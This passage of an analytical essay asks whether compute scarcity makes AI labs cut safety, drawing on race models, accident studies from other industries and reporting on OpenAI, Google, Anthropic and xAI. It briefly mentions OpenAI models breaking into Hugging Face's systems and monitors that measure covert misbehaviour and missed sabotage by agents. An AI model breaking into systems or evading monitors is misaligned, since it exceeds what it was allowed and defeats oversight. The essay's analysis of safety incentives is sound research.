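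Restricting only the runner-up's compute widens the lead and makes the leader safer, while restricting only the leader's does the opposite. An equal restriction is harder to judge, but if it halves every team's capability, it also halves the lead and makes the leader less safe. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Halving the range, to between 0 and 0.5, raises it to 83 per cent.

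Jensen and colleagues' model produces a different result because its contest depends on the ratio between labs, which doesn't change when every lab is cut by the same proportion. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the gain from taking risks is fixed, like the time a lab saves by skipping tests. Jensen and colleagues' model is closer to the case of dropping a monitor, where the gain grows with the size of the lab. An industry-wide shortage might therefore increase the pressure to rush tests without changing the temptation to drop monitoring.

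*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the risk to both states falls if it draws level.

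So relative scarcity could make a lab take more risks or fewer. A lab pushed slightly behind an equal rival might start taking risks, while one that was already close behind might stop if pushed far behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, supports the idea that trailing leads to risk-taking. Participants played in pairs as rival companies for at least five rounds. Each could develop its technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most steps by the end gained technological supremacy. This is only mild evidence about labs, because people in a short game may take risks more readily than a company with billions of dollars at stake.

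### Races that unfold over time

In the models discussed so far, labs make a single choice about safety or decide when to deploy. A compute shortage also changes how fast labs can progress, which affects whether they can hold back without losing too much.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI capability, at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a speed g below 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time while the most capable system is above the threshold, but not while it is below. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate a and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate b.

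In the simplest version the danger above the threshold is a constant rate λ, and the result depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)a, the firms may settle into racing or into pacing, where they advance no faster than safety does.
- If λ is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

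Two firms in the middle range can both keep racing even though each would prefer that both slow down, because neither gains by slowing down alone if its rival is certain to race.

A compute shortage would lower the firms' top speed. With a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms may or may not race. If their compute is halved and speed varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the top speed falls from 1 to 0.71. The cutoffs then drop to about 0.21 and 0.41 if safety research keeps its old pace, or to about 0.35 and 0.71 if it slows in the same proportion. In both cases, racing is no longer an equilibrium because λ is above both cutoffs. The firms would gain less from each month of racing, but the monthly danger would be the same.

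The cutoffs depend on the difference between the top speed and the speed of safety, so a shortage makes restraint harder only if it lowers the speed of safety by more than it lowers the top speed. Here the speed of safety would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.21, a drop of almost 60 per cent, while development slows by 29 per cent. That would require a strong form of premise 2. One weakness of this calculation is that safety progress in the model comes from outside the firms at a fixed rate, so they can't cut it even if they want to.

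Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. If firms hide their strongest models until release, one that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices, and the longer that takes, the harder pacing is to sustain. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that suspect a rival will never stop. In its model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low enough. Changing the price of chips does little to solve either problem.

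Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model how speed affects the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, chosen to benefit the labs jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If the labs keep racing but each must raise the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance falls only to 53.6 per cent.

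In this scenario, slowing down does far more than a fivefold increase in the safety share. The 75 per cent is a judgment taken from a worked example, not an estimate. The model also favours slow development in one respect, because safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that goes to safety, so a lab with half the chips learns just as fast. The slowdown comes from a rule about how labs use their compute while the supply keeps growing, which is a different policy from restricting the supply of chips.

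### How many labs are racing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closest to asking whether more resources make labs safer. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical threshold.

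Below that number, a firm expects to gain from building AGI. Above it, firms expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would still be hit by a catastrophe another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. According to the same article, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then put more into safety as well as capability. Restricting compute could therefore backfire in an industry of two or three labs and help in a crowded one.

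Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, so a restriction that drives some labs out of the market could reduce risk even if it raises the price of compute for the rest. But nobody knows the critical number of firms for the real industry, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for the firms and how likely they are to cause one.

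### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Economic growth theory offers a broader reason to think that scarcity is bad for safety. Charles Jones (2016) modelled a society that divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) applied similar reasoning to existential risk, with scientists working on either consumption or safety technology. As Gan explains, both found that a society moves resources towards safety as it grows richer, provided that the wellbeing gained from extra consumption falls fast enough as people consume more.

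An example shows why the speed matters. Suppose a year of life at consumption c gives a person 5 − 1/c units of utility. At a consumption of 1, the year gives 4 units of utility and extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1 per unit, so people would trade about 4 units of consumption for another year. At a consumption of 2, the year gives 4.5 units of utility, but extra consumption adds only a quarter as much as before, so another year is worth 18 units of consumption. Doubling consumption has therefore multiplied the value of a year of life, measured in consumption, by four and a half. People with these preferences spend a growing share of their income on staying alive as they get richer.

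If AI makes a society richer, a restriction that slows AI would delay the time when people are willing to pay for strict safety. This supports premise 4, but it applies to a society choosing for itself rather than to a lab. In Jensen and colleagues' payoff, a lab values every dollar the same, so getting richer doesn't make it care less about winning the prize. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on others. And doubling a company's chips gives its shareholders no obvious reason to want a smaller share of the market.

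The wealth argument works better for voters and governments, who might demand stricter rules as they get richer. Timing is still a problem, because the growth models describe changes that build up as incomes rise, while Gan's scenario covers only 18 months. In Gan's model of how a single lab should divide its compute, the best policy uses compute for safety early, partly because the danger ends when the period does and knowledge gained early protects against more of that danger.

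### What researchers would have to measure

Whether more expensive compute makes identical labs safer depends on two effects, which researchers could estimate directly without finding α, β and θ separately. The first is how much safer a system becomes when a lab doubles only its safety compute. The second is how much less safe it becomes when the lab doubles only its capability compute. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling safety compute raises the odds that a system is safe from 9:1 to 12.7:1. Doubling capability compute lowers them to 7.6:1 if θ is 0.5, and to 4.5:1 if θ is 2. A price rise that affects every lab makes AI safer if the loss from doubling capability compute is proportionally larger than the gain from doubling safety compute.

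Nobody can observe the odds of a catastrophe, so researchers would have to measure substitutes. Labs could record how often attacks on their safeguards succeed, how often models misbehave covertly in tests, and how much sabotage the monitors miss, for models of several sizes and with several levels of safety compute. Better methods complicate the measurements. When a new classifier does the same job with a small fraction of the compute, A has gone up, but this doesn't show how safety responds to compute when the method is fixed.

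The hints conflict. Jensen and colleagues pointed to 2022 research in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates with size, which suggests a low safety tax. But those models were chatbots, and harmlessness meant giving inoffensive answers. The Hugging Face breach and Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed suggest the opposite. If the warning is right, θ may now be well above the dividing line for the most capable systems, and more expensive compute would reduce risk. This is a guess based on two pieces of news, and it deserves little weight until somebody publishes the slopes.

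For unequal labs, researchers lack data on how a lab's testing time, and the share of its agents' work that it monitors, change as its lead over the next lab grows or shrinks. They would also need several years of data on each lab's total compute and the share it spends on safety, because safety can improve even as that share falls. The cleanest test would be a price rise that hit every lab at once. When only one lab runs short of compute, it also falls behind, so researchers can't tell from its record alone whether the shortage or falling behind made it cut corners.

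## What other industries show about money trouble and safety

Airlines, factories, hospitals and mines have much longer safety records than AI labs, and many firms in these industries have run short of money. Researchers have compared the firms' finances with their accidents. Most companies don't track what they spend on safety, so researchers count injuries, crashes and deaths instead.

### Airlines

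*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compares the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin the year before. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating expenses. The delay matters because an accident costs money, so low profits in the same year could be its result rather than its cause. Rose also allowed for flight length, foreign airports, conditions in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time.

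A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the effect was larger and more precisely estimated. The link is therefore unlikely to exist only because some airlines have good managers who both make money and avoid crashes.

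The effect was strongest at small carriers, where the same rise in margin went with 16 to 21 per cent fewer accidents, although one of the three estimates is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest airlines. This may be because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), watches them more closely.

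Several earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose thinks this is because they covered few airlines over short periods, and accidents are too rare for such small samples to show much.

Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely at airlines very close to their profit targets. The risk fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its target, according to *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a BYU News release from Madsen's university. Madsen thinks people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. The public-health blog The Pump Handle reported that Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found something similar in workplace injuries. Companies that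 just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them completely or beat them comfortably.

If Madsen is right, a severe shortage may be less dangerous than a mild one, because an airline can hope to reach its target by skipping some maintenance only if it is already close.

### Factories and other workplaces

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. Comparing different years at the same workplace, they found that injuries were 5.6 per cent higher the year after the company's debt rose by 22 percentage points relative to its assets (one standard deviation). A company's future debt had no relation to its current injuries, so injuries are less likely to have caused the debt. But cash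 flow and cash reserves, which should also matter, showed no link to injuries once they compared each workplace with itself.

They then looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up just as some companies had large debts to repay.
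- During the 2000s, oil prices swung widely, which changed the cash available to non-oil workplaces whose owners also produced oil.

In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries fell when firms gained cash and rose when they ran short. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. The crisis comparison is weak because injury rates in the two groups were already following different trends, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces at 19 firms. Still, the three events affected mostly different companies, so it is unlikely that all three results are wrong in the same direction.

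Randall Filer and Devra Golbe, however, found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the 2003 study's sample was small and that a firm can save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

The safety record of private equity buyouts is harder to reconcile with the theory that debt makes firms dangerous. Investors typically fund a buyout partly by loading the company with debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0 per cent after buyouts, compared with similar workplaces. The fall was smaller where the new debt was larger, so debt still seems to have done some harm, but better management outweighed it. Executives told the researchers that their companies had monitored operations more closely and gone back to their core business.

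Pressure from lenders may make companies less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety gets worse after companies break the terms of their loans and creditors push them to cut costs. Rich companies can also put themselves under pressure to cut costs. BP could easily have afforded to replace a worn valve at its Texas City refinery, but decided not to. The US Chemical Safety Board cited that decision when it partly blamed cost-cutting for the 2005 explosion there, which killed 15 workers.

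### Hospitals that lost credit

In hospitals, the harm falls on patients. In *Merchants of death*, Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2022) studied the period from 2010 to 2016, when American regulators began testing whether large banks could survive a crisis. Tested banks lent less to risky borrowers and charged them more. Many hospitals are risky borrowers, and they had no influence over which banks regulators tested.

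The affected hospitals became more profitable. They admitted 2.35 more patients per bed each year without adding doctors, and patient revenue rose by 5.7 per cent. But care got worse. Staff more often failed to give heart-attack patients and others the right treatment in time, more patients had to come back within a month, and deaths from pneumonia rose by 859 a year across these hospitals.

An AI lab could do something similar by serving more customers on each chip and monitoring less of what its models do. The hospital study also shows that an organisation can look financially healthier while becoming less safe.

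### Did these firms cut safety first?

Premise 2 is that a lab short of compute cuts safety more than it cuts other work. Injury rates are partial evidence for this. Cohn and Wardlaw measured injuries per hour worked, so if a factory had cut production and safety in equal proportion, its injury rate should have stayed roughly the same. The rate rose, which suggests that safety fell faster than production.

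But firms short of money also cut other things that pay off slowly, such as new equipment, so safety may have suffered no more than the rest of their investment. In an AI lab, serving customers brings in money now, while capability research pays off later. A lab that behaved like these factories would keep serving customers and cut both safety and capability research. The studies don't show which of the two it would cut more.

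### Mines with plenty of cash

A lab can be rich and still short of chips. The best evidence about that situation comes from mining. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates a shortage of money from the cost of slowing production, using data on American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine that produces it has more money for safety equipment, but each hour of worker training or machine repairs also costs it more in lost sales.

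The lost sales mattered more. A 1 per cent rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.15 per cent more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker, and inspectors found 0.13 per cent more safety violations. Injuries rose among experienced workers too, so the increase did not come only from mines hiring new workers, who are more likely to get hurt, when prices are high.

To isolate the effect of money, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine can spend some of the extra cash at the gold mine, where an hour of work is worth no more than before. When the prices of metals from a company's other mines rose by 1 per cent, a mine's injury rate fell by 0.021 per cent. So extra money did make mines safer when companies had no added incentive to move workers and machines from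 safety to production.

A lab with more customers than it can serve is much like a mine during a price boom. The mining results suggest that such a lab would neglect safety work that needs chips but might improve safety work that mainly needs staff.

The mining evidence applies better to labs overwhelmed by demand than to labs cut off from chips by export controls. An export control takes chips away without making the lab's product more valuable. With fewer chips, another hour of sales may be worth more to the lab, but so may another hour of safety testing.

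### Firms that could not pay for a disaster

A firm might also neglect safety because it has little to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot fully pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It saves society $10 million on average, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the firm $1 million on average. The firm will skip the precaution even if it can afford the $5 million.

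A firm that wants a precaution but can't afford it will buy it if someone lends it the money. But the firm in the example wouldn't buy it even with a loan, because it would still have only $100 million of its own to lose. It would need at least $500 million at stake for the precaution to be worth buying.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that Shavell's analysis treats care as taking effort, not money. This matters because victims can no longer claim money that a firm has spent on care. A firm that expects to go bankrupt anyway therefore doesn't bear the full cost of its care.

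Most of the injuries in Cohn and Wardlaw's data were too small for this motive to explain. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a firm roughly $99,000, which a large public company can pay. A lack of funds, or pressure to save them, explains these injuries better. For airlines, Rose could not tell the two motives apart.

For AI, the size of the possible harm matters more than whether a lab is rich or poor. Suppose one lab is worth $5 billion and another $500 billion. If a model causes $50 billion of damage, the small lab can pay for a tenth of it and the large lab for all of it, so the large lab has much more reason to be careful. If the damage is $10 trillion, the small lab can pay for 0.05 per cent and the large one for 5 per cent, so neither has nearly enough at stake. More chips would not solve this problem, and a chip shortage makes it worse only if it also makes the lab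 worth much less.

Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both can reduce risk but may also shut out firms that ought to be operating. Insurance works best when the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, because otherwise it weakens the firm's reason to take care. An insurer of AI labs would have to know, for example, how much of their agents' work the labs actually monitor.

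### How AI labs differ

Airline accidents are frequent enough that people can learn from them. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged 1.35 accidents a year each, most of them not fatal. Crashes are also hard to hide, and insurers, employees and passengers have reasons to punish a careless airline. An AI lab, by contrast, can reduce its monitoring for months without outsiders knowing, and the first serious accident might be very large.

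Visible disasters can change how a whole industry behaves. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, found that in the second year after a mining disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 per cent, while productivity fell by 11 per cent. The mines were no richer than before, but their operators had more reason to fear an accident.

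Rose found no effect at the largest airlines, but the data can't show whether close oversight or easy access to money explains this. If oversight explains it, labs may be more likely to let safety slip when resources are tight, because their regulators have far less experience than the FAA. If access to money explains it, the best-funded labs should resemble the large airlines.

Much of the harm from AI would also fall on people who have no dealings with the lab. Factory owners bear some of the cost of the injuries they cause, through higher wages and lost work, yet Cohn and Wardlaw found that safety suffered when money was short. A lab would bear a smaller share of the cost of the harm it causes, but this is true of rich labs too, so it doesn't show that scarcity makes the problem worse.

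Finally, an airline short of money flies much the same aircraft as before, but a lab short of compute may build a weaker AI system. In Jensen and colleagues' model, that can improve safety overall when the safety tax is high. We therefore can't infer from aviation accident rates whether a compute shortage raises the total risk from AI, even if they are some evidence of how labs would treat safety work.

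### How much this supports premise 2

Evidence from other industries moderately supports premise 2 for labs that are short of money. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance that such a lab would cut safety more than its other work might reasonably raise that to about 60 per cent. The measured effects are mostly modest, management can outweigh them, and the studies don't separate safety from other long-term investment.

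The odds should move less for a lab that has money but can't get chips, perhaps to 55 per cent for compute-heavy work such as monitoring. The mining results point slightly the other way for safety work that depends mainly on staff.

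## What American labs did when compute was short

American labs can legally buy any chip that a supplier will sell them. When they run short of compute, the cause is price, slow construction or a decision by their own managers, so their record can be used to test premise 2 without the effects of export controls. The best-documented case began with a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

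In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never got close to that, according to about half a dozen people who knew its work and spoke anonymously to Fortune. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute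 held back its more ambitious ideas.

The promise was vague, and one source said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent of the compute in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

It also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table below uses the 2023 figure as a stand-in for what OpenAI had secured that July. The true number is lower if OpenAI counted only chips already running, and could be higher if it counted chips on order.

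| Reading of the promise | H100 equivalents for the team | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth in every year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| A twentieth in every year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Even on the generous reading, the promise would have cost OpenAI little more than a hundredth of its compute by the end of 2025.

Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, writing on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. At least six safety researchers from other teams had also left in the preceding months.

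In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team had received between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips (quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily, 1 to 2 per cent of it in May 2024 equalled roughly 1,700 to 3,400 H100s, well under a twentieth of the 2023 total. These numbers fit OpenAI's pledge only if it left most of the compute for the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team before its first year was up.

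OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike in a public reply and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and put less weight on theories about future ones. The team's researchers told the New Yorker they believed OpenAI was saving its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The New Yorker also reported that Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

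### Shortage or priorities?

OpenAI's teams wanted more compute than the company had in 2023 and 2024, but its supply was growing so fast that the shortage explains only part of what happened. At the 2024 pace, OpenAI's compute grew by a quarter about every two months. The company could have given the team a full fifth of the total and left everyone else with what they'd had two months earlier.

Two months can matter in a close race, so executives had a reason to refuse. More chips for everyone would not have removed that reason, because OpenAI's rivals would have had more too.

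The timing also suggests that OpenAI's priorities affected the team's access to compute. Five of Kahn's sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the trouble had been there from the start. On either account, Leike found compute increasingly hard to get while OpenAI's total was rising quickly.

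Nobody has reported how often executives refused flex requests from the teams building new models. If they refused most of those too, the Superalignment team was treated like other teams, but if they usually approved them, the case that they neglected safety is much stronger.

The episode still supports premise 2 a little. A team that gets the lowest priority while compute is growing will probably not get the highest when compute shrinks. But closing a team this small frees little compute. If a lab loses half its chips and closes a safety team that used 2 per cent of the original total, it recovers only 4 per cent of what it lost.

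The reported 1 to 2 per cent also covers only one team, and OpenAI did other safety work. Superalignment studied systems that did not exist yet, so its research was far from any product. Altman and Brockman's reply suggests that they preferred safety work on models OpenAI was about to release. Superalignment may have received less compute partly because its work would not be useful until much later, if ever.

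### The shortage of 2026

By 2026 the whole American industry was short of compute. Axios reported in April that record capital spending, which it expected to reach nearly $700 billion at the largest cloud companies that year, wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *硅谷AI现状*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. New data centres would not help soon, because more than 60 per cent of those due in 2027 were not yet under construction as of May, according to a JPMorgan analysis cited in Tech Brew's *Meta's too hungry for Gemini*.

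The shortage led enemies to work together. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article by Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), describes an alliance between Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei had first asked Meta for compute, but Meta declined, 华尔街见闻 reported. In May, Musk's company SpaceX, which also runs the AI lab xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, or about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Google is also renting about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Tech Brew.

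Even so, the two leading start-ups were growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

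A lab growing as fast as Anthropic could let the share of its compute that goes to safety fall by three quarters in a year, and its safety teams would still have as much compute as before. They might still feel short of it, because the models they study would be larger and every other team's compute would be growing quickly.

### Who went without

Capability researchers lose compute too, as happened at Google. In 2024 the company paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher who had left to found a start-up. Clark and colleagues report that less than two years later, Shazeer wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He soon left for OpenAI. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) dates the move to June.

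Google took chips from Shazeer even though it had paid billions to hire him, so a lab that refuses a safety team's request for compute does not necessarily hold safety in contempt. But his case shows little about how capability research as a whole fared. Google moved the compute to another project, and if that project was also meant to build better models, capability research lost nothing overall.

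Paying customers were a bigger rival for the chips. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reported that some of Google's AI researchers felt they were losing out to customers, and that access to chips affected which projects they chose and which leaders they sided with. Google replied that it had a rigorous process for allocating compute. Demis Hassabis had long complained that his projects lacked compute, which played some part in his decision to step down as head of Google DeepMind, according to 华尔街见闻. Google cofounder Sergey Brin sometimes moved chips to projects he thought important. The shortage also forced Google's cloud business to turn down outside deals, according to The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*.

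OpenAI's overall use of compute also shifted towards customers. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. The amount going to research still rose steeply, because half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than twice its entire fleet a year earlier. "Research and development" here includes safety research, and no published figure shows safety's share. When Anthropic got its chips from SpaceX, it raised the usage limits for its coding tool and for developers who build on its models, so customers were the first to benefit visibly.

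This resembles the factories in the studies of workplace injuries, which may have kept production going while all the work whose benefits come later suffered. It gives some support to the idea that a shortage holds back safety research, but equal support to the idea that it holds back capability research. Premise 2 requires safety research to suffer more than capability research, and the American reporting can't show whether it did.

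One piece of evidence goes against premise 2. In the middle of the 2026 shortage, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its agents. This monitoring adds about a fifth to the inference compute of the work it covers, and it should be the easiest safety work to cut when chips are scarce. A serious accident evidently influenced OpenAI's decision more than the shortage did, at least for a few months.

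### Compute and safety grades at five labs

If scarcity makes labs careless, labs with more compute should have better safety records. The best public safety grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the scores, out of 4.3, with Epoch AI's compute estimates for the five American labs that both sources cover.

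| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Safety score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.01 | C |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.66 | C+ |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.65 | F |

These grades are only weak evidence for the scarcity argument. The three labs with the most compute have the three best grades, and the lab with the least has the worst. But 14 of the 120 possible rankings of five labs match the compute ranking at least this well, so a pattern this strong would turn up about 12 per cent of the time even if compute and safety were unrelated. The compute estimates are also uncertain enough that several labs could change places in the compute ranking.

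xAI is a poor example of a lab that scarcity made careless. It had less compute than its American rivals, but about six times as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, when the Superalignment team was at work. The index's authors found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and the company fell from fourth place to seventh. In the same period, its parent was renting out chips by the hundred thousand. A lab that can spare that many chips can run a standard set of safety tests, and xAI would need people and a decision from its managers far more than it would need hardware.

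Anthropic does not fit the scarcity argument either. It had less compute than OpenAI, had to limit its customers' use, and sought chips from competitors, yet it came first on safety. Scarcity may have reduced its safety work, but not enough to put it behind better-supplied labs.

The index is only a rough guide to this question, because it mostly covers things that take few chips. Of its 37 indicators, 18 concern safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The six on risk assessment depend more directly on running tests. On those six, the Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+, but places OpenAI slightly ahead because its evaluations are broader and its outside testing is more varied. That slight lead could come from having the most compute or from having a larger testing staff.

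The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do. Fear of falling behind explains this better than scarcity does. Scarcity cannot have made the promises hard to keep, because these are the four best-supplied labs in the table and a pause frees chips.

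### Tests cut short by deadlines

Labs can also run out of time. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester, who had been given six months, said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Criddle's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. METR, a nonprofit testing group, also said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

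OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a fair point about automated tests, which can run side by side, so a lab with plenty of chips can do in a day what once took weeks. Extra compute would help with safety there, but it helps much less when people have to probe a model, notice something odd and think of what to try next. If GPT-4's worst abilities took testers two months to find, a faster set of standard questions might have missed them.

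OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025, the year it gained the most chips. Its testers lost time that same year, so scarcity is a poor explanation for the rush. Growth may even have made the rush worse, because more compute lets a lab finish models faster and leaves less time between releases.

Skipping a safety review does not necessarily save compute. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's board during many hours of briefing.

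### What comparisons between so few labs can show

xAI is a counterexample to the claim that ample compute always makes a lab careful, and Anthropic is a counterexample to the claim that a shortage always makes a lab less careful than its better-supplied rivals. Neither case rules out the weaker and more plausible claim that a shortage makes each lab somewhat less careful than it would otherwise have been. Comparing five labs can't test that claim, because they differ in too many other ways, including their founders' beliefs, their age, what they sell and whom they can hire. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a lab with a reputation for safety may win cautious business customers and use the revenue to buy more chips.

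Following a single lab over time avoids some of these problems, since its founders and culture change slowly. But a lab's compute, its lead over competitors and its models' abilities all change together, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI spent less time testing as its compute grew, but its lead over rivals was also shrinking. It expanded its monitoring during a compute shortage, but this was also just after a break-in.

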